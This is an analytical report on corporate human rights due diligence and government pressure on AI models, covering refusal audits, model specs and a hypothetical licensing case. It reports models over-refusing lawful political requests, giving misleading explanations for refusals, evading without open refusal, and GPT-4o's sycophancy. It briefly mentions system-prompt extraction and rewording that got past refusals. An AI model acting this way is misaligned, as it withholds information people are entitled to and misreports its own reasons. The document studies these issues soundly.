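| Members of the UN Global Compact | 65% |
| Companies with a human rights policy | 62% |
| GNI members | 60% |
| Companies with a transparency report | 54% |
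| All technology companies | 48% |
| Companies with a code of conduct | 44% |
| Members of neither the Compact nor the GNI | 37% |
| Companies with none of these policies or reports | 36% |

The Resource Centre takes the higher response rates as a sign of genuine willingness to respect human rights. The rates could also be higher because companies with human rights policies employ people to answer such letters. The GNI's outside assessments don't seem to explain the difference, because members of the UN Global Compact, a voluntary pledge scheme without such assessments, responded slightly more often than GNI members.

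The count measures only whether a company replied, so a vague answer like Google's about its Saudi cloud region would presumably count as much as a full one. It also covers all human rights allegations, so the fall since 2018 may not reflect how companies treat questions about censorship. Still, Access Now had even less success with a narrower request. In 2025 it sent all 14 platforms in RDR's index a recommendation for improvement, and only Meta and Microsoft had replied by 20 October.

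### What the assessors say

Consultants who carry out assessments see things that never appear in a company's reports. James Harrison, a law professor at the University of Warwick, contacted 35 of them and interviewed 22 in the first half of 2022. To find leading practitioners, he started with people who had published assessments and a professional mailing list, then asked each person to recommend others. Companies had paid all of them to do assessments, in industries from mining and farming to shipping and technology. *Human Rights Due Diligence* (Harrison 2023) sorts their difficulties into method, power and competition.

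The consultants disagreed about basic questions of method, such as whether an assessment must include talking to the people affected. A consultant can visit a mine and interview its neighbours, but can't interview a representative sample of a product's three billion users. Those who worked for technology companies often spoke to experts on vulnerable groups instead, partly because clients wanted to keep new products secret before launch. The consultants were still fairly confident in their methods, but that confidence is hard to share when the product is a search engine for a country where users can go to prison for what they look up.

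Clients also limited what the consultants could find. Some ruled out awkward subjects, such as land or trade unions, or decided which workers a consultant could meet. Local managers sometimes refused to cooperate with an assessment that headquarters had ordered. One consultant removed a finding that bullying by leaders was "pervasive", hoping the company would engage with the rest of the report. Other companies promised to publish an assessment but changed their minds when they saw the results.

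The consultants' accounts of what happened next support the suspicion that companies avoid expensive advice, though the public technology cases are too few to confirm it. Companies tended to deal first with problems that were cheap to fix, and one consultant said that many refused to act when change was costly. Some outcomes were better. One consultant expected a client to throw the report away but later learned that the client had trained its staff and brought in an expert.

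Competition makes it harder for careful consultants to insist on better work. Several had lost contracts to cheaper rivals who did little or no fieldwork. In one case, a consultant found that a company's suppliers were implicated in the sexual exploitation of children. The company approached another that used the same suppliers, but the second company denied there was a problem because its own assessment had found nothing. That was apparently because its assessor had interviewed only people within the company and ignored suppliers and local communities.

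Harrison chose respected consultants to interview, so ordinary practice may be worse than what they described. But consultants who lose contracts to cheaper competitors have a motive to criticise those competitors, and Harrison did not interview the clients. Most of the consultants also never learned whether their advice had worked.

An experiment on factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat offers evidence that a more independent assessor would change what a company does, which none of the evidence above establishes. Factories there normally chose and paid their own environmental auditors. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to about half the factories in their study, paid the auditors from a central fund and had some of their readings rechecked. Under the usual system,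 auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true levels were higher. The assigned auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories they audited cut pollution.

The GNI lets companies choose and pay their assessors, as Gujarat did. Its board could assign the assessors itself and pay them from membership fees. The gain might be smaller than in Gujarat, where a regulator could punish polluters and anyone with the right instrument could remeasure a chimney's emissions, which isn't possible for a company's decision to hand over a user's data.

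### Do binding laws do better?

Courts can obtain information that voluntary schemes don't. According to Ndiwalana, Telenor admitted in 2026, in response to legal action, that it had given Myanmar's junta call logs and location data on suspected opponents.

Reporting laws may also affect what companies disclose. Telecom companies outside Europe and the United States recently made some of their largest gains in governance. RDR suggests that an EU directive on sustainability reporting may have helped, because it covers board oversight and risk management. If so, companies improved on the subjects the law covered while the industry became less open about shutdowns.

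**France's 2017 vigilance law** requires French companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide, counting their subsidiaries, to publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm to human rights. The plan must cover the companies they control and their regular suppliers. If a company ignores a formal notice for three months, a court can order it to comply. Victims can also sue for damages.

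This law can cover a company's dealings with foreign censors. Orange, for example, controls phone companies in Africa and the Middle East that governments can order to cut off the internet. The law doesn't cover Google or Meta, because neither has a French company that large. It also seems better at improving companies' plans than at changing their decisions. In the first ruling on the merits under the law, in December 2023, a Paris court told the postal group La Poste to map its risks properly but declined to dictate specific measures for protecting subcontracted workers. A judge who took the same approach to Orange would ask whether it had planned for a shutdown order but probably wouldn't consider whether it should have refused one.

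The EU's **Digital Services Act** requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services every year, including risks to free expression, and to reduce them. Each company hires auditors to check its compliance, then publishes the results with confidential parts removed. Fines can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The first fine, €120 million against X in December 2025, concerned misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not X's risk assessments.

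Article 34 limits the assessments to risks "in the Union", so they don't cover Facebook's concessions to Vietnam or Bing's filter in China. Censorship elsewhere would count only if it spilled over into the Union. For example, if Bing's Chinese restrictions affected searches in Germany, as they did in the United States, Microsoft would have to treat that as a European risk.

The Act also reveals an error in RDR's results, in the opposite direction from the one about Baidu. RDR reported in 2025 that some of the largest companies were failing to assess how their content rules and targeted advertising affect users' rights. The Act had required the biggest platforms to examine both since 2023, at least for Europe, so the companies had almost certainly done some of the work that RDR recorded as missing. RDR missed it because it considered only policies in force on 1 August 2024, and the platforms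 published their first reports that November.

**The EU due diligence directive.** The EU adopted this directive in 2024 and narrowed it in early 2026, before any company had to comply. Member states have until July 2028 to put it into national law, and companies must comply from July 2029. It will apply to EU companies with more than 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion in turnover, and to foreign companies with more than €1.5 billion in turnover inside the EU. The 2024 thresholds were 1,000 employees and €450 million. The amendments also dropped the common EU rules on victims' right to sue, leaving liability to national law, and capped fines at 3 percent of worldwide turnover. When Harrison wrote, the EU was proposing to cover about 15,000 companies, and consultants feared a rush of cheap, superficial assessments. The narrower scope makes such a rush less likely, but only because it exempts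 most of those companies.

Of the three laws, the directive could apply most broadly to American companies' dealings with foreign governments. It covers a company's own operations and its subsidiaries anywhere in the world, and its list of rights includes protection from unlawful interference with privacy. A company that handed a dissident's emails to the police, as Yahoo did, would be accountable under the directive if it did enough business in Europe. The directive covers censorship less clearly because freedom of expression isn't on the list. That right counts only through a general clause on other treaty rights, which applies if the company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The directive mostly doesn't cover what customers do with a service, so it would not have required Google to examine how Israel's military would use Project Nimbus.

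Even where the directive applies, it requires "appropriate measures" and does not guarantee a result. A company whose employees face arrest could plausibly argue that it had no appropriate way to refuse. Outright prohibitions leave less room for that argument and have already affected decisions in two of the cases. Telenor sold its Myanmar network rather than breach European sanctions, and Apple gave up legal ownership of its Chinese customers' data because American law barred it from handing the data to the police. Both companies complied with the law, but their users lost protection. To protect those users, a law would also have to restrict the sale of a network or the transfer of user data.

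## What do governments demand of AI models, and how have AI companies answered?

Most demands in the earlier cases concerned something that already existed and that an official could identify, such as a post, an app or a user's records. An AI model writes a new answer to each question, so a government that dislikes the answers has to get the developer to change the model or the service around it, or else control who can use it.

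### Where a state's limits can enter

A developer first trains a model on an enormous collection of text, much of it from the internet. A state that publishes a great deal of its own media and deletes its critics' writing changes that collection without ordering the developer to do anything. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers writing in Nature found that several of Anthropic's and OpenAI's models could reproduce distinctive phrases from Chinese state-coordinated media at rates of 3 to nearly 10 percent. A user is very unlikely to notice this influence, and the developer may not know about it either.

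Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, adopt a certain tone and decline some requests. Users can see when a model refuses, even if they can't see why, but they can easily miss what it leaves out. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of the Chinese model DeepSeek, found few refusals but many answers that omitted or reworded sensitive material. Some answers also used more of the vocabulary of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper.

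A service's operator can also give the model hidden instructions, called a system message, before the user's question. The operator can change these in minutes without retraining the model. Users don't normally see them, though people sometimes trick a model into repeating them. In February 2025, users discovered that the system message for Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, included an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an employee. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI promises never to use system messages to intentionally compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

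Filters are separate programs that check a question before it reaches the model, or an answer before it reaches the user. They are often easy to notice because the user gets an error message. Alibaba's Qwen service, for example, reports that "data inspection" has failed. A filter that substitutes a bland answer is much harder to detect.

Blocking by country is obvious to users, but they may not know whether the government or the company is responsible. A localised model, which a developer adapts to one country's language, law or political limits, can combine several of these methods. Users could find its limits by comparing its answers with the global version's, but only if they have access to both.

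The method also determines how far a limit spreads. Filters and blocks affect only the company's own service and can stop at a border. A limit learned in training is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers, so every copy of the model has it. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research finding that DeepSeek's R1 model kept its political limits across languages and passed them to models that learned from it. When Bing's Chinese filter affected American users, Microsoft could correct a setting. Removing a limit from a model's weights takes more training, and the developer can't recall copies that other people have downloaded.

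### China tests models before release

China makes the most detailed demands. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) summarises the country's Interim Measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. AI services must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Companies must also use lawful training data, and must screen and retrain their models to prevent illegal content.

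A service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before launching. By November 2025, 611 generative AI services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

The regulator also checks on companies after launch. It ran a campaign against the "abuse of AI technology" from April to July 2025, and publicly reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data sources and that 360 had improved the software it uses to recognise and block politically sensitive content. This is unusually direct evidence that state demands changed AI systems, though the regulator had an interest in showing results.

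As with search engines, the state bans broad categories and leaves the company to work out the details. But the regulator can now keep a whole product off the market before anyone has used it. The Global Network Initiative's *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI*, published in October 2025, adds that China holds developers strictly liable for what their models produce. A developer penalized only for what it lets through has good reason to block too much. The GNI warns governments about this effect of liability rules in general.

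### Demands from other governments

The GNI's brief goes beyond censorship to cover binding laws, voluntary standards, investment, government purchasing and informal pressure, and whether each affects infrastructure, model development or model use. Russia, for instance, imposes political requirements on model outputs, and Russia, Turkey and China have each blocked some AI services entirely.

In July 2025, a Turkish court ordered a ban on Grok after it insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdogan and others in replies on X. Because the replies were public, officials could find and block them like anyone else's posts. Officials have no comparable way to find insults in private chatbot conversations, which gives them a reason to make demands about the whole service.

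India's best-known dispute began in February 2024, when a user asked Google's Gemini whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. Gemini answered that some experts had described his policies that way. A minister said the answer broke Indian law, and about a week later the technology ministry told companies to get its permission before releasing unreliable or insufficiently tested models. The ministry dropped this requirement after two weeks. Google said it had worked quickly to address the problem. In March it also restricted Gemini's answers about elections in India, but it had announced such limits in December 2023, before the dispute began.

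India may require testing again. In November 2026, Akila News, a Gujarati-language news site, reported that the government was considering mandatory safety tests for advanced models before release and might give the public about 60 days to comment. Although the stated purpose is safety, a test before release would give officials an opportunity to ask for political changes, so its published criteria would matter a great deal.

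Elected governments elsewhere have also tried to influence AI models' output. In a July 2025 executive order, Trump directed US federal agencies to buy only AI systems free of "top-down ideological bias". Missouri's attorney general threatened to investigate AI companies for alleged political bias after their chatbots ranked Trump unfavourably. Members of Congress from both parties wrote to xAI about antisemitic and violent posts by Grok.

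The executive order is much less intrusive than China's rules because it covers only what the government buys. But a developer that sells the same model to all its customers may change it for everyone to keep federal contracts. The order also does poorly on the first part of the three-part test, which requires rules to be precise. As the GNI notes, it is unclear how a company would define bias or prove that its model had none. The threat from Missouri is worse in this respect, since it gave companies no order to contest. The letter to xAI had a more defensible aim, because international law allows states to restrict incitement to hatred, but a letter from legislators is not a legal process either.

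The US government has also restricted who can use a model. In June 2026, it issued an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 model (Kumar, *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development*). *Trump's Anthropic and OpenAI restrictions come under fire* (Combs, 2026) reported growing criticism of the White House's limits on the newest models. India responded by planning AI infrastructure under domestic control. By November, it was considering asking sectors such as defence and aerospace to avoid foreign frontier models (Business Standard, *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models*, 2026). Avoiding foreign models is a reasonable precaution against losing access, but it would also give a larger share of the market to Indian developers, who are more exposed to pressure from their own government.

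### Which countries companies don't serve

OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in China or Russia. They lose little by staying out of China, since the government began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023 and would have to approve any public service. Their absence means they have no Chinese version to censor, which is the clearest way to avoid the problem Microsoft has with Bing. It also leaves people in China with domestic models, unless they can use a VPN.

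Human rights seem to have played a limited part in these decisions. When Anthropic extended its restrictions in September 2025 to companies with majority Chinese ownership, it mainly cited national security. A company that leaves a country off its list for security reasons could add it if relations improved, even if the censorship had not changed.

Meta has released the weights of its Llama models for anyone to download. It can't apply a country's new limits to copies that people already run on their own computers, and a government can't get those copies back by threatening Meta. A local developer can also retrain a copy to repeat the government's views.

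### A version of ChatGPT for the Emirates

OpenAI launched a programme in May 2025 to build AI projects with national governments. Axios asked how far the company would go in customising ChatGPT for them (*OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, 2025). An answer began to emerge in February 2026 in the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy that severely restricts political speech.

*OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that OpenAI was working with G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirati government. G42's chairman is the president's brother and the country's national security adviser. The version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the Emirates hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line. OpenAI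 would build it by training its existing model further, which is much cheaper than making a new one.

The global version of ChatGPT would remain available to the public in the UAE. Where Emirati law prohibits some content, OpenAI plans to adapt the answers and tell users when it does. Google.cn took the same approach in 2006, when it told Chinese users that it had left out some results. Such notices help users because they know to look elsewhere, but they still don't get the answer.

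On the day of the report, OpenAI set out its policy in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026). The policy allows localisation to affect ChatGPT's language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts". If the law requires an omission, each response must identify the type of information missing and give the reason. The company's example of localisation is a harmless pilot for students in Estonia that uses the local curriculum.

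These promises seem to conflict with a chatbot that follows a monarchy's political line. They may not cover it, because OpenAI makes them for services it provides directly to consumers, and G42's version is for the government. Other promises cover every use of OpenAI's models, including bans on persecution, mass surveillance and "eroding participation in civic processes". A model that politely avoided criticism of the ruling family might break none of these bans. The details were still unsettled when Albergotti wrote, so this gap in the policy may not have affected the final product.

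### Gulf money and data centres

The Emirates have several kinds of leverage over OpenAI. MGX, an investment company that G42 backs, bought OpenAI shares in October 2025. Albergotti reported that Abu Dhabi might also matter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as he tried to raise a further $50 billion. G42 is building a one-gigawatt data centre campus as part of Stargate, the infrastructure project that OpenAI leads with the Japanese investor SoftBank. No public evidence connects this money to the terms of the localised ChatGPT, but OpenAI would be negotiating them with a group that also supplies it with capital and computing power.

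Its competitors have Gulf ties too. In a memo that WIRED published in July 2025, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told staff that the company would seek Gulf investment even though this would probably enrich dictators. He still opposed large training centres in the region because they would give authoritarian governments control over part of the AI supply chain. That November, xAI and Humain, a Saudi state-backed company, announced plans to build a 500-megawatt data centre and deploy Grok across Saudi Arabia.

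Amodei's distinction is sensible but incomplete. A small shareholder can sell its shares or decline to invest again, while a government that hosts a data centre can cut off the power, and the company can't take the building elsewhere. But a company that needs to raise money every year may care almost as much about an investor's goodwill as about a host government's.

Local data centres can also make it easier for a government to obtain what users write. Since November 2025, OpenAI has let business customers in the Emirates store their data there (Cabral, 2025, *OpenAI rolls out free data residency service for business users*). Yahoo, by contrast, kept its Vietnamese users' data outside Vietnam. The Emirati businesses choose local storage, but their employees may have no say in it.

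### Government access to conversations

AI companies may keep prompts, conversations and what their systems infer about users, and people often tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine. *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla 2026) summarises a GNI discussion of these risks. An AI agent with access to someone's email or browser may also collect private messages, screenshots and passwords. Police can ask who entered a particular prompt, rather than request the records of someone they have already identified. American investigators did this in a child safety case, using prompts that a ChatGPT user had shared with an undercover officer. That request was narrow and helped solve a serious crime, but a government could use the same technique to find everyone who asked for help with a protest leaflet. A company can hand over only what it has kept and can link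 to a user, so its decisions about storage matter as much as they did for Yahoo.

### Missing counts

OpenAI and Anthropic publish counts of government requests for user data, but there appear to be no comparable counts of demands to change a model's answers. In July 2026, Meta's Oversight Board complained that it was unclear how AI companies deal with laws that conflict with human rights. It asked them to disclose such demands at every stage, from training to use. Even a complete count would miss much of the government's influence on models in China, where companies restrict models to win approval and may never receive a demand about a particular answer.

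The GNI's assessments have only begun to cover AI. In the 2025 assessments, according to Anjum, Zoom described how it evaluates the effects of AI features on privacy. Outsiders cannot learn from this how a company would respond to a government demand to alter political content.

### Testing what models refuse

Without counts of demands, the best evidence comes from asking models the same questions and comparing their answers.

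Pan and Xu asked nine models, four of them Chinese, 145 questions about Chinese politics. They repeated each question 100 times, in both Chinese and English for most models. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 3 percent of the time. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. Most of the models dated from 2023, so the figures are a poor guide to current products.

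In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer models with requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. They wrote each request in three versions, about China, a foreign democracy and an invented place, changing only the place names and the word for the government. In English, the four main Chinese models refused 86 percent of the requests about China, 24 percent of those about a foreign democracy and 29 percent of those about an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the cities were Chinese.

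The requests also varied in whether they supported the government and whether they involved organising other people. The Chinese models refused 54 percent of requests to organise support for a government, but 42 percent of requests to criticise one without organising anybody. This fits earlier research on Chinese censorship, which found that officials worry more about collective action than criticism.

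Results depended heavily on how the researchers counted. When they repeated the test in Chinese, the models evaded the request without openly refusing in 23 percent of political answers, compared with 2 percent in English. In a separate test, automated rewording got the Chinese models to comply with about three-quarters of the English requests they had first refused. This gives some support to Albergotti's view that governments will find models harder to control than social media, at least when users are determined.

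The third study, the Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), looked beyond China. It tested ten models from six companies in March 2026, in English and from an Australian internet address, by asking for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in ten places. The models refused 34 percent of requests about Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, which enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and 14 percent of requests about Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

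The average hides very large differences. These are the models for which the board gives both rates in its text:

| Model | Refused, less restrictive places | Refused, restrictive places |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23% | 24% |
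| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0% | 0% |

The models' explanations for refusing were often misleading. Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes wrote that it would not make protest flyers about any political leader, but it made all five that the researchers requested about Trump and all five about King Charles, and none about Xi Jinping. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the king, which does not bind a user in Australia.

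### State pressure or a developer's caution?

A model may refuse a request because a government demanded that it refuse, because the developer wants to avoid controversy, or because it learned to refuse from its training data. These refusals look the same from outside, so researchers have to compare cases in which the explanations predict different results.

Pan and Xu found that the Chinese models refused far fewer of 30 less sensitive questions about Chinese politics than of the rest. Models that were simply weaker or more cautious should have refused both sets about as often. Switching from Chinese to English made less difference than switching from a Chinese developer to an American one, so the language of the training data can't explain the whole gap. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study from before the 2023 rules, also refused much less than the others. One early model is weak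 evidence about the effect of a law, and Pan and Xu say their study does not prove causation.

Liu and colleagues changed only the country in their requests, so general caution about politics can't explain the difference in refusals. But the American models they tested also refused 23 percent of requests about China and none about the foreign democracy, even though Chinese regulators had not approved those models. Their developers may have wanted to protect users who could go to prison for organising a petition, or the models may have learned to treat Chinese politics as dangerous. A gap alone therefore doesn't prove state pressure. The case for state pressure is strong because the gap was much larger in the Chinese models, the rules are published, and a regulator names the companies it has corrected.

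*InfoOps Bench* (2026) instead compares how often models help with well-founded claims critical of China and with harmless claims on other subjects. For ten of the 19 models, the rate for the claims about China was less than 10 percentage points below the rate for the harmless ones. Claude Opus 5 helped with 83 percent of the claims about China and 70 percent of the harmless ones, which suggests that it is broadly cautious about politics and does not give Beijing special protection.

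The Oversight Board's results are harder to attribute to governments. Its researchers switched off the cloud providers' optional filters, so the refusals probably came from the models themselves. Models broadly refused more requests about places with repressive laws, but Taiwan was an exception. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5 percent of requests about Taiwan, which has strong protections for speech, and 7.5 percent of those about the other four less restrictive places. (The board's Taiwan figures for several other companies' models contradict the totals it gives elsewhere.) Since Taiwan's laws gave the model no reason to refuse, a learned tendency to avoid disputed subjects would better explain its refusals.

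Google's Gemini 3 Pro refused 30 percent of requests about restrictive countries, while its Gemini 3 Flash refused none. A government order to Google, or a company-wide policy of pleasing those governments, should have affected both models. The discrepancy more likely comes from differences in how Google trained them, and Google could presumably have found it by running a similar test before release.

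## How would due diligence be applied to a model specification or refusal policy?

A test can show that two models refuse different requests, but testers need a standard for judging which refusals are wrong. AI developers have begun to write such standards for themselves. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier developers from around the world now publish model specifications, though they have little independent guidance on writing them.

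### OpenAI's rules on politics and local law

OpenAI first published its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it many times. The 27 October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) starts with "red-line principles" for every use of OpenAI's models and calls human safety and human rights "paramount to OpenAI's mission". It then sorts its more detailed rules into five levels of authority. Nobody can override root rules in a conversation, and only OpenAI can change system rules. Businesses that build on the models can change developer rules, and users can change user rules. Guidelines are the weakest level because the context of a conversation alone can override them.

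A rule's level of authority largely determines how well it would survive a government's demand. The most important rule on political subjects, "No topic is off limits", is only a guideline. Under this rule, refusing to discuss a polarising subject is a kind of agenda, because it favours the status quo. OpenAI illustrates the rule with a question about Tiananmen Square, for which the correct answer describes the massacre and China's censorship of it. OpenAI's two examples of wrong answers are a plain refusal and a cheerful paragraph about the square's cultural significance.

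The rule on local law is a system rule, three levels above "No topic is off limits", so it takes precedence if the two conflict. It requires the model to operate within local law as far as the red lines allow. The model must tell users when it has left something out for legal reasons, as OpenAI promised again in February 2026. It must also point out anything OpenAI was legally required to add, which would include an official statement. OpenAI promises that localising ChatGPT will never override a rule above the guideline level, but "No topic is off limits" is only a guideline, and the promise has an exception for legal compliance. A user who asks about Tiananmen is therefore well protected in Toronto, but in a country that bans the answer, the user is mainly entitled to a notice that something is missing.

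Even the notice may be easy to avoid. OpenAI gives businesses "broad latitude" to restrict what their own chatbots discuss. A government could direct its demand to a local company that uses OpenAI's model, and the company could tell the model to avoid the subject. Users might then get no notice, because the omission would look like a business decision.

The October 2025 version also lists protecting OpenAI's "license to operate" as one of its three goals. The phrase is a business metaphor, but a regulator can require a company to have an actual license.

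OpenAI replaced that version several times in 2026, most recently on 29 October. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced that the document now rests on five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the red lines unchanged and the levels of authority much the same, but more emphasis in the description of root rules on preventing violations of applicable laws. That emphasis is sensible where the laws are decent, but under a repressive government the applicable laws may include a ban on discussing an opposition party.

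### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic's equivalent, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), relies less on rules and more on the character Anthropic wants the model to have. According to an expert comment from the University of Oxford (2026), the constitution never uses the term "human rights", although the 2023 version referred to the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Many of its standards still overlap with human rights, such as privacy, equal treatment, access to information and political freedom. It does not explicitly include other rights, such as the right to liberty and freedom of religion.

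The constitution is stronger on government pressure. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage under which Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks. The passage compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. A government that wants a model to hide an opposition party is arguably trying to concentrate power in this way. But the passage concerns giving help, not withholding it, so Claude could refuse both to write the government's propaganda and to describe the opposition without clearly breaking the rule.

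Anthropic has accepted some harm to its business to keep a limit of this kind. Tech Policy Press' *In Claude We Trust* reports that the US Department of Defense designated the company a supply-chain risk because it would not allow Claude to be used for mass domestic surveillance or lethal autonomous weapons. The department signed a contract with OpenAI instead. But Anthropic's managers made the decision to refuse those uses, so it is little evidence of what the model would do under the constitution.

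There is also some reason to doubt that citing human rights changes a model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest refusal rate in the Oversight Board's figures for restrictive places, though Anthropic released it in May 2025, when the company's published constitution still referred to the Universal Declaration. This is only one model, and the published text may have had little influence on its political refusals.

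### Methods for assessing generative AI

OpenAI has published one exercise that resembles part of an impact assessment. The company asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to review its models' behaviour on value-sensitive subjects, compared their preferences with the Model Spec, and changed or clarified some rules as a result. It left other differences unresolved because it found the proposed changes impractical.

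OpenAI's exercise was a public consultation, which starts from what a broad sample of people prefer. An impact assessment would start with the people who could be hurt most, even if there are very few of them. About a third of OpenAI's participants lived in the United States, and all of them had to read English, which would exclude many of the people a censoring government is likely to target. A majority might also be happy for a model to stay silent about an unpopular minority.

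An assessment has to examine the model as well as the document. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' specifications, describes significant gaps. In April 2025, for example, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o excessively flattering, which the Model Spec prohibited. OpenAI acknowledged that October that its models did not yet fully reflect the Model Spec.

Several organisations have developed methods for this work. B-Tech, a UN human rights office project that applies the Guiding Principles to technology, has an initiative on due diligence for generative AI. Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* says the initiative aims to produce practical guidance for companies that assess AI systems. BSR's *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Impact Assessment* says a company can carry out an assessment as a separate exercise or build it into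 product development. Building it into development suits AI models better, because a separate report could be out of date before anyone approved it.

Betsy Popken, director of the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, described the core of the method at a symposium recorded in the National Academies' *Issues at the Intersection of Engineering and Human Rights* (2025). As under the Guiding Principles, the assessor ranks the risks, then considers the company's involvement and leverage. A company can take all these steps before launch.

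Popken also discussed AI assessments on a GNI call that *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments* (Yang, 2026) summarised in December. The other two researchers who spoke were Vyoma Raman, who works with the Berkeley centre, and Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society group. Wisniak argued that companies should assess AI agents by specific use and sector, because the same technology can book a haircut or probe a government's computer systems. She singled out policing and immigration enforcement, where the most autonomous systems tend to target the people least able to object.

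This advice is hard to apply to a model specification, since one document covers nearly every use of the model. Assessing it in general would probably produce a list of every right in the Universal Declaration with a paragraph under each. A more useful assessment would examine one rule, one country and one demand.

### A licence with a condition

Suppose a developer wants to launch its chatbot in a country where it expects 4 million users. The media regulator will grant a licence if the model refuses all questions about the Harvest Party. The party won 18 percent of the vote at the last election and has never used violence, but a court dissolved it for "undermining national unity". The next election is eight months away. (The country, the party, the developer and all the figures are invented.)

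The developer should first get the condition in writing and find out what it covers. "All questions about the party" could include its election results and legal status, a student's essay on its history, and a request to draft its leaflets, though the regulator may care only about the leaflets.

Next the developer has to work out who could be harmed. This includes voters and journalists, but also former party members, who are easier to overlook and may need to know whether their old membership is now a crime. People outside the country could also lose answers if the developer trains the refusal into the model's weights. The developer should also consider people whom the model could harm by answering, such as a party member whose address a user is trying to find.

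A company would have to consult some members of the affected groups, and doing so inside the country could put them in danger. Exiled members, defence lawyers and foreign researchers are safer to approach. Masaar's *Human Rights Impact Assessments* summarises ECNL's framework for such consultation, which calls for a shared purpose, a trustworthy process and a visible impact. Visible impact is the hardest for a company that wants to keep its negotiations with a regulator secret, because the people it consulted would need to learn what it changed.

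### How bad is each harm?

The developer might rate the harms like this:

| Harm | Scale | Scope | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police obtain records of who asked about the party | Very high | A few thousand users | No |
| The model reveals a member's address or writes a threat | Very high | A few people | No |
| Former members can't learn whether they risk prosecution | High | 60,000 people | Often not |
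| Voters can't learn about the party | Moderate | Up to 4 million users | Not after the election |
| A crude filter blocks farmers' questions about the harvest | Low | 300,000 users | Yes |

The last three harms come from refusing too much. They restrict freedom of expression, which includes the right to seek and receive information. A developer that thinks only about dangerous answers will treat refusal as the safe choice and overlook these harms. Answering everything would also cause harm, because a threat or a leaked address violates other people's rights to security and privacy.

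The most severe harm would be a side effect of how the service carries out the regulator's demand. To refuse questions about the party, the service has to recognise them, and if it stores the results, it creates a list of people who asked. The police could then demand the list. Only a few thousand users would be on it, but some of them could go to prison, as Shi Tao did. The developer should therefore deal with this harm first, by deleting the filter's results immediately and never linking them to an account.

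That may not be enough if the chatbot remembers past conversations. ECNL cites research in which language models inferred people's location, income and sex from anonymous Reddit profiles with up to 85 percent accuracy, as Yang reports. A model with memory might infer that a user supports the Harvest Party from remarks that never mention it. The developer could switch off memory in this country, but that would make the product worse.

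### Does the condition pass the three-part test?

The condition probably fails the first part, which requires restrictions to be set by law in precise terms. A court dissolved the party under a law, but "undermining national unity" could describe almost any opposition. The developer should also ask which statute lets a media regulator ban questions about a dissolved party. If there is none, the developer has a legal argument to use in the negotiations and perhaps in court.

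On the second part, the government would cite national security or public order. Both can be legitimate aims, but keeping voters from thinking about a rival before an election is not one.

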